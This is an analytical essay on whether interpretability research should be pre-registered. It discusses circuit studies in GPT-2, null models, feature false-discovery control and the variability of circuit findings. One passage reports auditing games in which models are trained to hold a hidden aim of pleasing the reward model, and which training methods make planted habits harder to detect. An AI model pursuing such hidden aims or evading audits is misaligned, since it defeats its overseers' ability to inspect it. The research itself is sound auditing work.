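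How far this excuses the field depends on the project. A researcher asking what the basic units of a language model are has little to register, while one asking whether eight named heads take over in sentences about lending already has units, a measure and a prediction. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to questions that are easier to test, using proxy tasks on which researchers can check whether a method helps. Where researchers agree on such a task, the field's youth is a weaker excuse.

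### Starting without a question

Exploration also takes up more of a project than is apparent from the finished paper. Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides research into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Researchers test hypotheses mainly in the third stage, and in the fourth they condense the findings into a few claims with evidence that would persuade a sceptic. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he gives the example of a researcher who begins by asking what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. After some exploring, she may arrive at the hypothesis that the model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. In his experience, most of the work goes into finding a question like this, which is often easy to turn into a precise hypothesis.

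Nanda thinks that junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already be testing something. They feel bad about having no clear goal when they are still exploring. Requiring every project to start with a registered hypothesis would probably make this worse. Even in the third stage, he expects researchers to return briefly to exploration when an experiment turns out not to make sense or a result looks strange.

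Danielle Navarro, who builds computational models of how people learn and reason, has a similar reason for registering little of her work. In her essay for the Psychonomic Society, she writes that very few of her analyses are genuinely confirmatory, because she rarely trusts her theories enough to choose an analysis before she has seen the data. Only her creativity limits the models she could build, and existing theory rules out few of them. While she is building one, she has no analysis plan to register and only the vaguest idea of what the final model will look like. She does think that stating a plan in advance helps prevent innocent self-deception in confirmatory analyses, and says she should do it more often.

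Planning is harder to justify when experiments are fast. Nanda considers short feedback loops one of interpretability's big advantages over the rest of machine learning, because researchers can see the result of an idea soon after having it. Each result changes what is worth trying next. If an experiment takes ten minutes and planning it takes an hour, a researcher who registers every experiment will spend most of her day writing plans, many of which will be out of date before she can use them. However, none of the registration proposals described earlier requires registering every experiment. Nanda recommends writing a plan for at least the current stage of a project, but spending no more than a few hours on it and expecting to deviate from it a lot.

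### Surprises

At the Psychonomic Society's 2018 meeting, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin argued that "science is post hoc", that most progress comes from unexpected results, and that this counts against the general use of pre-registration. In his view, much scientific progress consists of causal accounts of the processes behind data, which researchers build to explain qualitative patterns across many conditions. Interpretability researchers generally try to build accounts of this kind.

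Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Nathan Evans replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*. They objected to the inference but left open whether science is mostly post hoc. Researchers who register a plan can still follow up unexpected results, and can even abandon the plan if they say so. The plan only lets readers see which findings the researchers predicted. *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling* (2024) gives the same answer to people who worry that Alexander Fleming would have missed penicillin if he had registered his study. He could have carried out his plan and still kept looking at his bacterial cultures.

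The backup heads in GPT-2 are a good test case. Suppose Wang and colleagues had registered a plan before they ablated the three Name Movers. They believed that these heads supply the correct name, so they might have predicted that ablating them would cut the average logit difference of 3.56 at least in half, and specified that a fall of less than 20% would refute the hypothesis. The actual fall was 5%, to about 3.4, which would have refuted the Name Mover hypothesis under the plan.

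But the three heads do copy names, as the team's separate copying test had indicated. The prediction failed because it also assumed that the other heads would behave as before, which the plan would probably not have mentioned. The team discovered that they didn't only by measuring the other heads' direct effect again after the ablation. Nobody would have planned this measurement without already suspecting that there were backups. A team that did only what it had planned would have rejected a largely correct hypothesis and missed one of the most interesting results in the paper.

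A team that treated the plan as a minimum would have reported the failed prediction, then the second measurement, labelled as exploratory, and then the backup heads. Readers would also have had proof that the result was a surprise. So the example is an argument against plans that forbid further work, and Wagenmakers and Evans accept that such plans would be harmful. They acknowledge that some reviewers might enforce a registration as if it were law, which they say would greatly limit people who build models.

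Having a plan may also lead researchers to stop exploring, even when they are free to continue. *Means to valuable exploration* (Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that having a hypothesis severely impairs people's ability to detect striking patterns in data. If that holds in interpretability, freedom to explore after the test is less useful than it seems, and a researcher would do better to explore before she settles on a prediction. But the effect comes from having a hypothesis, so it would be just as strong if she didn't pre-register it.

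Wagenmakers and Evans insist that the usual statistics lose their meaning after free exploration. Suppose a model of some data starts with odds of 1 to 100, and the data should raise those odds by a factor of 10, to 1 to 10. If a researcher thought of the model because it seemed to suit those data, she has already raised its odds informally. When she then tests it on the same data, she multiplies by 10 again and arrives at even odds. She has counted the evidence twice, and she probably can't undo the first count, because people are bad at remembering what they believed before they saw a result.

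Olah and Jermyn think that some findings are too striking for this to matter much. They look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it must reflect something in the object rather than noise or a measurement artefact. Their examples include the cells that Robert Hooke saw under his microscope and the weights between curve detectors, which are neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves. The cells would be just as real if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull things first.

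The arithmetic of multiple tests supports them. If noise would produce a certain pattern only once in a trillion charts, a researcher who looked at a million charts and published the best would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being fooled by noise. But noise is only one of the alternative explanations. Olah and Jermyn warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, can look richly structured mainly because the original image was. Many claims in interpretability are also about effects of moderate size, such as whether a head belongs in a circuit, where no such pattern can show whether the claim is true. Olah and Jermyn also say that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and they mention in passing that they hope researchers who run significance tests have pre-registered their hypotheses.

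### Side effects of a registration rule

The objections so far concern what one researcher loses by planning too early. Anders Søgaard, Daniel Hershcovich and Miryam de Lhoneux were more interested in how preregistration would affect a whole field. They wrote *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* mostly as a conversation between Zeny, who favours registration, and Socart, who doubts it.

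Socart's main example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages. The researchers found that the model could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, even between different scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how they could have predicted these findings, or even that structure would matter more than, say, common ancestry. Zeny replies that they could have listed the possibilities in advance, or simply called the work exploratory. Socart points out that a plan no longer restricts researchers if it has too many hypotheses or if they keep updating it. This seems right, which makes Zeny's second answer the better one.

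Socart then argues that HARKing is sometimes defensible. In Socart's example, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but a rival wins on the first three datasets. Ann changes her hypothesis and publishes the result, vaguely implying that she had expected it. Bob keeps his hypothesis and searches for three other datasets on which his favourite wins. Socart thinks Ann has done less damage, and fears that researchers who commit to a hypothesis will behave more like Bob. Zeny would let Ann reclassify her work as exploratory, so that she can change her hypothesis without pretending she expected the result.

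Socart also suspects that people who publicly commit to a prediction become more invested in it and interpret their results to fit it. He offers no evidence for this, and a public prediction also makes a failure harder to hide. His point about negative results is stronger. Ann can show that a technique can help by finding one setting in which it clearly does, but to show that it doesn't help, she would have to try every reasonable way of using it. An interpretability researcher who fails to find a circuit has the same problem, because another method might have found it. If she registered only one method, she can report that it failed, but she can hardly conclude that there is no circuit.

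Søgaard and colleagues propose registration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical or legal decision support. In most language research, they argue, other people can quickly repeat an experiment and correct it. By that standard, a study of name-copying in GPT-2 would not need registration, but a study claiming that an internal probe reliably detects deception probably would if a developer meant to rely on the probe.

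### What the label costs

In the dialogue, Socart also worries that if registration becomes a badge of honour, or helps a paper get accepted, supervisors will have a reason to steer students towards confirmatory projects. This is the dialogue's hardest worry to answer by pointing out that researchers remain free to explore. Zeny says he would welcome that bias, but someone who thinks interpretability still lacks the right concepts should not.

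Whether this would happen depends on whether the word "exploratory" lowers a paper's standing. Some loss is fair, because a positive result counts for much less if the researcher picked it from many, as the example with 20 hidden tests showed. Nanda asks authors to keep track of which results came before their claim and which after, and considers interpreting results after the fact "inherently less impressive" than confirming predictions with planned experiments. A reader who discounts an exploratory finding for this reason is using the label as its inventors intended. The label would do harm if readers treated the finding as worthless, or if reviewers rejected a paper that raises a good question because it doesn't also answer it.

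In psychology, Höfler and colleagues report that researchers almost always frame published studies as confirmatory, that results presented this way are more likely to be published, and that open exploration seems to be very rare. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path*, Hal Pashler argued in a 2018 lecture that textbooks should include only findings from preregistered studies. Höfler and colleagues also discuss the fear that mandatory registration would make all other research look like flawed confirmatory work. Their own rule might encourage that view, since it counts any analysis without a proper registration as exploratory, even if the researcher had planned it.

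This evidence is indirect. Authors may avoid the exploratory label because they expect reviewers to dislike it, whether or not reviewers do, and papers framed as confirmatory may differ in other ways. An experiment that gave reviewers the same paper with and without the label would be more convincing. Interpretability researchers may also be more receptive to exploratory work than psychologists are. Nanda says he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results, but he is well known, and a negative result is not the same as an exploratory one. Søgaard and colleagues propose letting authors reclassify a study without affecting whether it is accepted, but reviewers would have to follow that rule. On balance, the label probably does put a paper at some disadvantage, and the reply that registration "only labels" exploration dismisses this too quickly.

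### Transparent exploration

Höfler and colleagues want to solve this by keeping the label and raising the status of exploration. In transparent exploration, a researcher searches freely and reports every step, including those that found nothing. She may try many measures and form her hypothesis after seeing the results, because the harm of HARKing and selective analysis comes from hiding them. She ends with a claim that she expects to pass a severe test on new data, without saying that it has already passed one.

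Wang and colleagues did part of this in their companion post, but a full record would also include the dates and all the ideas that failed.

Navarro already works in roughly this way. She keeps notebooks that combine her code with her reasoning, and she uses git, a system that saves each change to her files with a short dated note. To get an equally detailed record from the Open Science Framework, she would have to file dozens of registrations for every project. She values the record because a researcher can easily make a favourite model look good by comparing it with weak rivals. Someone who can trace each of her decisions can work out which stronger rivals she could have built and test her model against those. In *Paths in strange spaces*, she similarly finds registration more useful as one of many ways to document a project than as a cure for misused statistics.

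Wagenmakers and Evans like the idea of a complete log, and note that its first entry, the researcher's initial thoughts, would already be an informal pre-registration. They also mention a way to keep some freedom in a confirmatory study. Wagenmakers and several colleagues pre-registered a data modeller's task, then gave the modeller a dataset in which they had shuffled the key variable. The modeller could look for a suitable model but could not tell which choices would favour the hypothesis. An interpretability team could try something similar by having one person scramble the labels on a set of activations while another decides how to train the probe.

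A log's completeness depends on the researcher, and few readers will work through hundreds of entries. For exploration in small models, some of the logging could be automated, since the experiments already run as code. As a simpler safeguard, Nanda suggests that anyone who presents individual cases show randomly selected examples alongside the striking ones. This takes a few minutes and gives readers better evidence about cherry-picking than a general assurance would.

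An exploratory finding remains unconfirmed even if the exploration was perfectly logged. Höfler and colleagues describe a chain of studies in which one researcher explores, another tests the resulting claim on new data, and a third modifies the claim if the test fails. They also allow a researcher to run her planned test first and then explore the same dataset as much as she likes, since what she finds can no longer influence the test. Wagenmakers and Evans accept that exploration may be the best way to begin in a field with no existing models, and that registering it may not be worth the time. They ask for registration when the researcher then tests her model on data she did not use to build it.

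## The case that better tests matter more than registration

Some critics think that registering a test adds little when researchers test the hypothesis on new data. Their philosophical argument is that whether a researcher had an idea before or after seeing a result does not settle how well the result supports the idea. Their practical argument is that being able to rerun a model at any time gives better protection than a dated plan. Both arguments are largely right, but neither fully deals with analyses that researchers tried and didn't report.

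### Rubin's argument

The psychologist Mark Rubin reviewed 17 supposed benefits of registration in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020). He concluded that registration does not help readers judge a finding if the researchers justify their current methods, share their data and code, and show that the finding survives other reasonable analyses.

Some people use "confirmatory" to mean "pre-registered", and then say that registration makes research more credible by marking it as confirmatory. Rubin points out that this is circular, since it amounts to saying that registered research is more credible because it is registered. This criticism does not apply to people who use Lange and colleagues' definition, which requires a hypothesis formulated in advance and new data, but not registration.

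But Rubin also doubts that "in advance" is the right test. Suppose a researcher gets a result and then finds a paper, published years before her experiment, with a hypothesis that predicts it. A registration can show only what she had in mind, and Rubin does not think the evidence depends on that.

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, set out the argument in more detail. It has four steps:

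1. A result cannot support a hypothesis if the researcher already used that result to justify the hypothesis. Advocates of registration agree.
2. A result can inspire a hypothesis without being part of its justification.
3. Readers can find out whether it is part of the justification by reading the justification.
4. So readers do not need to know when the researcher thought of the hypothesis.

Suppose a researcher ablates the three Name Mover heads in GPT-2 and sees almost no drop in the logit difference. She remembers that developers often train networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so might lead to spare components. From this she deduces that GPT-2 has backup heads. Her premises are about training and would be just as plausible without the ablation. On Rubin and Donkin's view, the small drop therefore supports her hypothesis, even though it prompted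 the hypothesis.

They also allow a researcher to form a hypothesis from one result and test it with a second, independent result from the same data. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they measured the other heads' direct effects after the ablation. However, the second result was not fully independent of the first, because the logit difference is roughly the sum of all the components' direct effects. If three large contributions disappear and the total hardly changes, other contributions must have grown. The new measurement could show which heads' contributions had grown, but it could hardly have shown that no contribution had.

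In Rubin and Donkin's own example, a researcher registers a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem using a five-item questionnaire. A reliability check then shows that one badly worded item has made the scale unreliable, so she drops it. Her unplanned four-item analysis is better than the planned one, and she chose it without regard to how men and women scored. Wang and colleagues' change of baseline is harder to judge, because they might not have looked for the flaw if the first result had been welcome.

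Rubin and Donkin claim that a particular exploratory test can be stronger than a particular confirmatory one, not that exploratory tests are usually stronger. They are right, so anyone who ranks studies by whether they were registered will sometimes rank them wrongly.

### What a date tells the reader

The best reply to Rubin is consistent with most of his argument. Readers can tell from a justification whether the researcher relied on the result, but not how many other hypotheses and analyses she would have been willing to report.

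The researcher in the sample registration chose average ablation after zero ablation gave a much smaller effect in her pilot. In an ordinary paper, she could have justified her choice without mentioning the pilot, and the paper would have passed Rubin and Donkin's check. As with the 20 hidden tests, her result would then have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Readers can learn something from a plan's date about how much searching came before the reported result, though the date is not itself evidence for the result.

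*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Error Statistics, 2026) defends registration on similar grounds, endorsing the view of Daniel Lakens and his colleagues that registration improves one part of research, the evaluation of how severely a study tested its hypothesis.

Rubin agrees that some kinds of searching are misleading, such as when a woman takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the positive one. But he thinks open data, a statement that the researchers have disclosed everything relevant, and a range of alternative analyses would expose such cases. He adds that a fraudulent researcher could run the experiment first and register it afterwards, which is especially easy with a public model.

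His solution suits interpretability better than psychology because running the alternative analyses takes little compute. A reader who sees results from both zero and average ablation has little need to know which one the researcher planned. Registering only one could even do harm. An essay for the Psychonomic Society argues that if equally justifiable analyses of the same data give different answers, the data cannot answer the question, and registering one arbitrary analysis will not reveal this. Interpretability researchers have found that such disagreements are a problem in practice. But a set of alternatives includes only those the researchers thought of and chose to report. A promise of full disclosure depends on their honesty as much as a registration's account of earlier pilot work does.

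Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, narrows the disagreement by accepting that registration may help readers judge severity as the philosopher Deborah Mayo understands it. He still denies that registration helps on Karl Popper's account of severity, or on Mayo's when researchers are allowed to deviate from the plan.

Rubin (2024) explains the problem with letting a researcher deviate from her planned analysis whenever the data turn out to be unsuitable for it. She would use different analyses on different samples, so nobody could calculate how often the whole procedure gives a false positive. This is a good objection to loose plans, but it applies much less to a plan that lists the conditions for switching, as Vaccaro's template allows, because the possible analyses are known in advance.

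### Fresh prompts

Rubin also argues that whether researchers need to correct for multiple tests depends on what they claim. Suppose a study tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. If the researchers claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, they need a correction, because any of the 20 tests could have supported that claim. But Rubin thinks they need no correction if they claim a link only for green, even if they hide the other 19 tests.

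Suppose again that none of the 144 heads matters for the task, and that the researcher reports the head whose ablation seems to hurt performance most. If the errors are independent, that head's measured effect will average about 2.6 standard errors. For a single head chosen beforehand, an effect at least that far from zero in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Restricting her claim to this one head, as Rubin suggests, does not account for her having chosen it because its error happened to be large.

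She can discover this without a correction or a registration by generating 500 fresh prompts and ablating only that head. The errors on the new prompts are independent of the errors on the old ones, so the expected effect is now zero. The 5% threshold has its usual meaning again because she is running only one test.

Suppose that one head has a real effect of three standard errors and the other 143 have none. She will pick the real head only about 60% of the time, because the luckiest useless head will often score higher. On the same number of fresh prompts, a useless head will average zero standard errors and the real one three. With four times as many prompts, the real one will average six. A psychologist would have to recruit four times as many people to get this improvement, but an interpretability researcher can probably run the extra prompts within minutes.

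Because prompts are easy to generate, she can also try another batch if the first fresh one is disappointing, and a useless head will probably pass sooner or later. Fresh prompts solve the problem of choosing among heads, but they do not prevent her from choosing among batches. A reader with access to the model can deal with this by testing the head on a new batch. If the model and code are public and somebody runs this test, the result is better evidence than a registration.

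Fresh prompts from the same template also repeat any mistake in the template. More sentences from Wang and colleagues' template would not have fixed their first baseline, which still contained the information they meant to remove. If the recipient's name always comes in the same position, testing new names will not show whether a head responds to the name or its position.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related limit for probes, correlations and other methods that observe activations without changing them. Let F(x) be the model's output when its activations are x. Suppose that a template keeps the activations constant in some direction ζ. Now imagine a second model with the output

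G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁),

where x₁ is the activation on one of the prompts. The extra term is zero for every prompt from the template, since none of them differs from x₁ in the direction ζ. The two models therefore give identical data, and every probe or correlation will come out the same. But if a researcher steers the activations along ζ, the models respond differently. More prompts from the template cannot help her tell the models apart, and neither can a registration. She needs to vary the template or intervene on the model.

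A claim about neural networks in general needs tests on networks from separate training runs, as in Bugaud's proposal, rather than more prompts. Ten thousand sentences run through one GPT-2 still test only one network.

### Random networks as a comparison

Some misleading results would hold up no matter how many new prompts they were tested on. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers.

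The team ran this random network on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. At each layer, they took the main directions in which the averages varied and tested whether each correlated with the reviewer's opinion of the film. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. A simple probe also predicted the opinions better than chance.

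The correlations also come from running many tests. The team deliberately left out the usual correction and did not expect the correlations to remain significant with it. The probe is a harder problem. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so "terrible" and "wonderful" still lead to different activations, and a classifier can learn the difference. The probe's accuracy is therefore real and could hold on new reviews, but it does not show that the network learned anything about opinions.

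A null model can reveal this. The researcher trains the same probe on *B* copies of the network with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so even a few copies can be enough to reach that threshold. The team tried this with 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies. The probe on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the team could not statistically distinguish its performance from that of the probes on the random copies at any layer.

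In a second experiment, the probe had to identify parts of speech, and only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, but much of it is available from the words themselves and survives the random layers, so a high score in those layers is weak evidence about what the model computes.

In a third experiment, the team tested whether Pythia-160M, a small model, represents where places are in the world. They randomised the model's later layers but kept its embeddings, the numbers that initially stand for each word. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After passing through the random layers, they explained about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So training the later layers does help, but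 much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The experiments use different null models because they test different things. If the team had also randomised the embeddings in the third experiment, the trained model would presumably have outperformed the null model by far more, but partly because of what the embeddings already contained. The choice of null model is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. Researchers could fix it in advance in a registration, or report results for several null models.

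Researchers can test circuits in much the same way, by measuring how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and comparing it with suitable alternatives. The paper credits Shi and colleagues (2024) with the closest existing version of this practice. Their *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds formal hypothesis tests to the usual measures of a circuit's quality, so readers get more than a single score.

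The difficulty of such a test depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. If a researcher draws 99 random sets of 26 heads and none keeps as much, the p-value is 0.01. But most of those sets will lack one or more of the Name Movers, so even a mediocre circuit could beat them. She could make the test harder by including the three Name Movers in every random set, or by running her whole search on networks with random weights. The second comparison is worth making because the paper cites studies in which researchers found many incompatible circuits in small networks, even when the weights were random.

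### False discoveries among features

Sparse autoencoders make the multiple-testing problem much larger, because one layer can have tens of thousands of features. A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is often stricter than a researcher needs when she is looking for promising features. She can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features she reports.

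Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tests features with a method called knockoffs. The study began with 32,768 features from one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, and kept the 512 that were most active on 4,096 film-review sentences. Enkhbayar then made a decoy for each feature, using random numbers that imitated the correlations among the real features but had no further connection to whether a review was positive. A classifier then predicted the reviewers' opinions from the 512 features and their 512 decoys.

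Each feature gets a score *W*, which is the size of the classifier's weight on the feature minus the size of its weight on the decoy. If the feature is useless, the decoy is as likely to win as the feature, so the number of decoys that win by a large margin gives an estimate of how many useless features have won by that margin. The method uses the lowest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

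With this target of 10%, 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys won by the same margin.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations, but the method cannot show that. A feature can fail because its effect is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences, or because another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also requires the decoys to resemble the features closely, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a bell curve. Some of the selected features were active on only about 5% of inputs, so their distribution was far from a bell curve. The 10% should probably be read as a target rather than the error rate achieved.

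Passing this test shows that a feature is associated with the labels, not that the model uses it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Their feature-finding method, which corrected for false discoveries, selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They say they chose this example after the main analysis, so it is only an illustration.

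Their broader results are stronger evidence. They used probes to predict whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the answer, and the predictions were right in only 17–35% of cases where the ablation had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activity, were right in 91–97%. A researcher who registered a probe-based prediction and tested it would have learned it was wrong, but would have needed the gradients to make a better one.

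### Hidden answers

Usually nobody knows the right explanation of a model's behaviour, so nobody can check how often a method finds it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden habit, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden aim was to get high scores from the reward model, which rates answers during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified this aim, with sparse autoencoders among their tools.

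This is a more severe test than most circuit studies face. A team can try 50 analyses and keep only one, but its answer will still be wrong if it has misidentified the habit. The game also includes a kind of registration, because each team must commit to an answer before learning the truth.

However, a method that finds a planted habit may not find one that arose naturally. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the results depend on how the habit is planted. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They made 61 models with seven training methods, then used these and some prompted models as teachers for 96 more. In this process, called distillation, a new model learns from a teacher's answers. Within each group, they tried to make the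 models show the habit equally often, so that none would be easier to catch just because it showed the habit more.

The results still varied widely. Investigators using the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, found the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The habit was usually among the hardest to find when the team worked it into the data for a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing unrelated text into the training data made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Earlier research had reported that such mixing reliably hides a habit.

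Shuffling the order of the training data changed little, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation, although the team checked this only for the cake habit. The models had about a billion parameters and the habits were much simpler than deception, so it is unclear how large the differences would be in the systems that people most want to audit. But a good score on one model with a planted habit is clearly weak evidence that the score will be good on another.

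Registration could prevent a team from testing its method on ten planted models and reporting only the three where it worked, but it cannot make those models resemble natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on models made in many different ways.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides such failures into four modes. It exempts exploratory work from its demands, and mentions pre-registered analyses as one way to help results build on one another. It does not address which modes registration would help with, though registration would help much more with some than with others.

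**Estimation error** covers results that vary with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, as well as missing corrections for multiple tests. Registration can prevent a researcher from trying ten seeds and reporting the best. But if a probe's accuracy varies between 70% and 90% depending on the seed, readers should not trust the result from a single seed, even one named in advance. The researcher has to run several seeds and report the spread.

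**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. If a behaviour depends on 80 heads, even the best circuit of 26 heads may reproduce it poorly. A registered pass mark would keep the researcher from lowering her standard when she sees the poor fit, but she would still have to explore to find a better kind of explanation.

A **mismatch between measure and claim** occurs when a researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another. For example, she may find that a probe can read the reviewer's opinion from a model's activations, then claim that the model uses that information. Registration can help a lot if the plan states what a pass would allow her to conclude, as the sample registration did, because readers can then see if she claims more in the abstract. But if she already believes that probes show what a model uses, she can register the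 mistaken claim and confirm it. A null model or a reviewer is more likely to reveal that mistake.

**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper describes it as the deepest of the four problems and gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so either part would be enough on its own.

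Suppose one researcher thinks the circuit consists of A alone. She registers the prediction that the network will still give the right output if she sets B to 0, and it does every time. Another researcher thinks the circuit consists of B alone, and his corresponding prediction also holds every time. Both tests used new data and followed an honest plan, but the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, because both predict every result perfectly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, since they are equally simple.

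They can make progress by forcing one part to take a value it would not normally have:

| Experiment | Real network | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "A and B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both parts predicts every row correctly. Once the researchers have thought of the last two experiments, they can register what each explanation predicts, which will prevent anyone from reinterpreting a failure. But a plan made earlier would have contained only the first two rows. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate rival explanations is still an open problem, and researchers may have to explore for a long time before they have anything useful to register.

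## How much analytic choices change interpretability findings

Pre-registering a study commits a researcher to one analysis specification. This protects readers only if another defensible specification could have led to a different conclusion. Several researchers have measured how often this happens for circuits.

### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

The most direct measurement of how much analytic choices change findings is in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). The paper starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how those systems work. If a provider includes a circuit in that documentation, a second analyst with the same model and software should arrive at a compatible account. Mahale tested how often this would happen with GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, the model and task that Wang and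 colleagues studied.

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but software can now do the search. It gives each connection between two components, known as an edge, a score for its influence on the behaviour, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges on the count used here. The analyst still has a lot to decide, and Mahale took every option from a published implementation: seven scoring methods, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted sentence, two versions of the prompts, five random samples of prompts, four metrics and three cut-offs. Two of the ablations make no use of corrupted sentences, so ablation and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The full grid is

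7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications.

Mahale pre-registered this multiverse in a dated entry in a public code repository, with numerical pass marks and two draft abstracts, one for each possible direction of the results. A separate file lists every deviation from the plan and records whether the decision came before or after the affected result. A repository the author controls is weaker evidence of timing than an independent registry, but the plan was detailed enough for readers to check the paper against it.

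More than half of the specifications in the grid yielded no claim. One scoring method crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which Mahale did not fix because the library was itself under test. Of the remaining 15,840 specifications, 8,279 found no circuit that met the cut-off, leaving 7,561 that yielded a claim. The losses were very uneven across metrics. Only 13 of 3,960 specifications failed under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is missing, but 78% failed under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does on its own. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. Mahale had seen this unevenness in a small trial run and disclosed it before locking the plan.

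A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. Each statement names the part of the model mainly responsible (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements.

### Counting disagreements

The main outcome was the flip rate, the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements:

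F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement *c*. Suppose ten specifications yield a claim, and five of them point to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle. They form 45 pairs. Ten pairs agree on "early", three on "late" and one on "middle", which makes 14. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or about 69%. The formula gives the same answer: 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90 ≈ 0.69.

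The flip rate in the real data was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine statements was about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other about where GPT-2 mainly does the task. Even under the plan's most lenient standard, a statement was fit to file only if at least 80% of specifications supported it.

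The plan had also predicted a flip rate above 20%. That was not a hard prediction to meet, because with only two possible statements, the flip rate is already about 20% when one specification in nine gives a different statement from the rest. But the actual rate was much higher, at 73.2%, and changing the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" kept it between 70% and 77%.

### How much of it is circuit size

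Mahale then recalculated the flip rate with various sources of disagreement removed.

| What the two specifications have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The scoring method | 70.2% |
| The kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| Nothing in particular, but the statement leaves out size | 57.3% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
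| The size of the circuit, and the statement leaves out size | 27.1% |

Making everyone use the same metric reduces disagreement more than any other single rule, but 59.4% of pairs still disagree. Circuit size matters much more. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and analysts set it only indirectly, through the cut-off rule. In the last row of the table, the two circuits are the same size and the statements concern only their location, yet 27.1% of pairs still disagree.

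The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, but this figure also depends on circuit size. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can share at most 0.1%, even if the large one contains the whole of the small one. Based on the number of circuits that Mahale lists at each size, about 47% of pairs could not have shared more than 4%, whichever edges they contained. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the circuits conflict.

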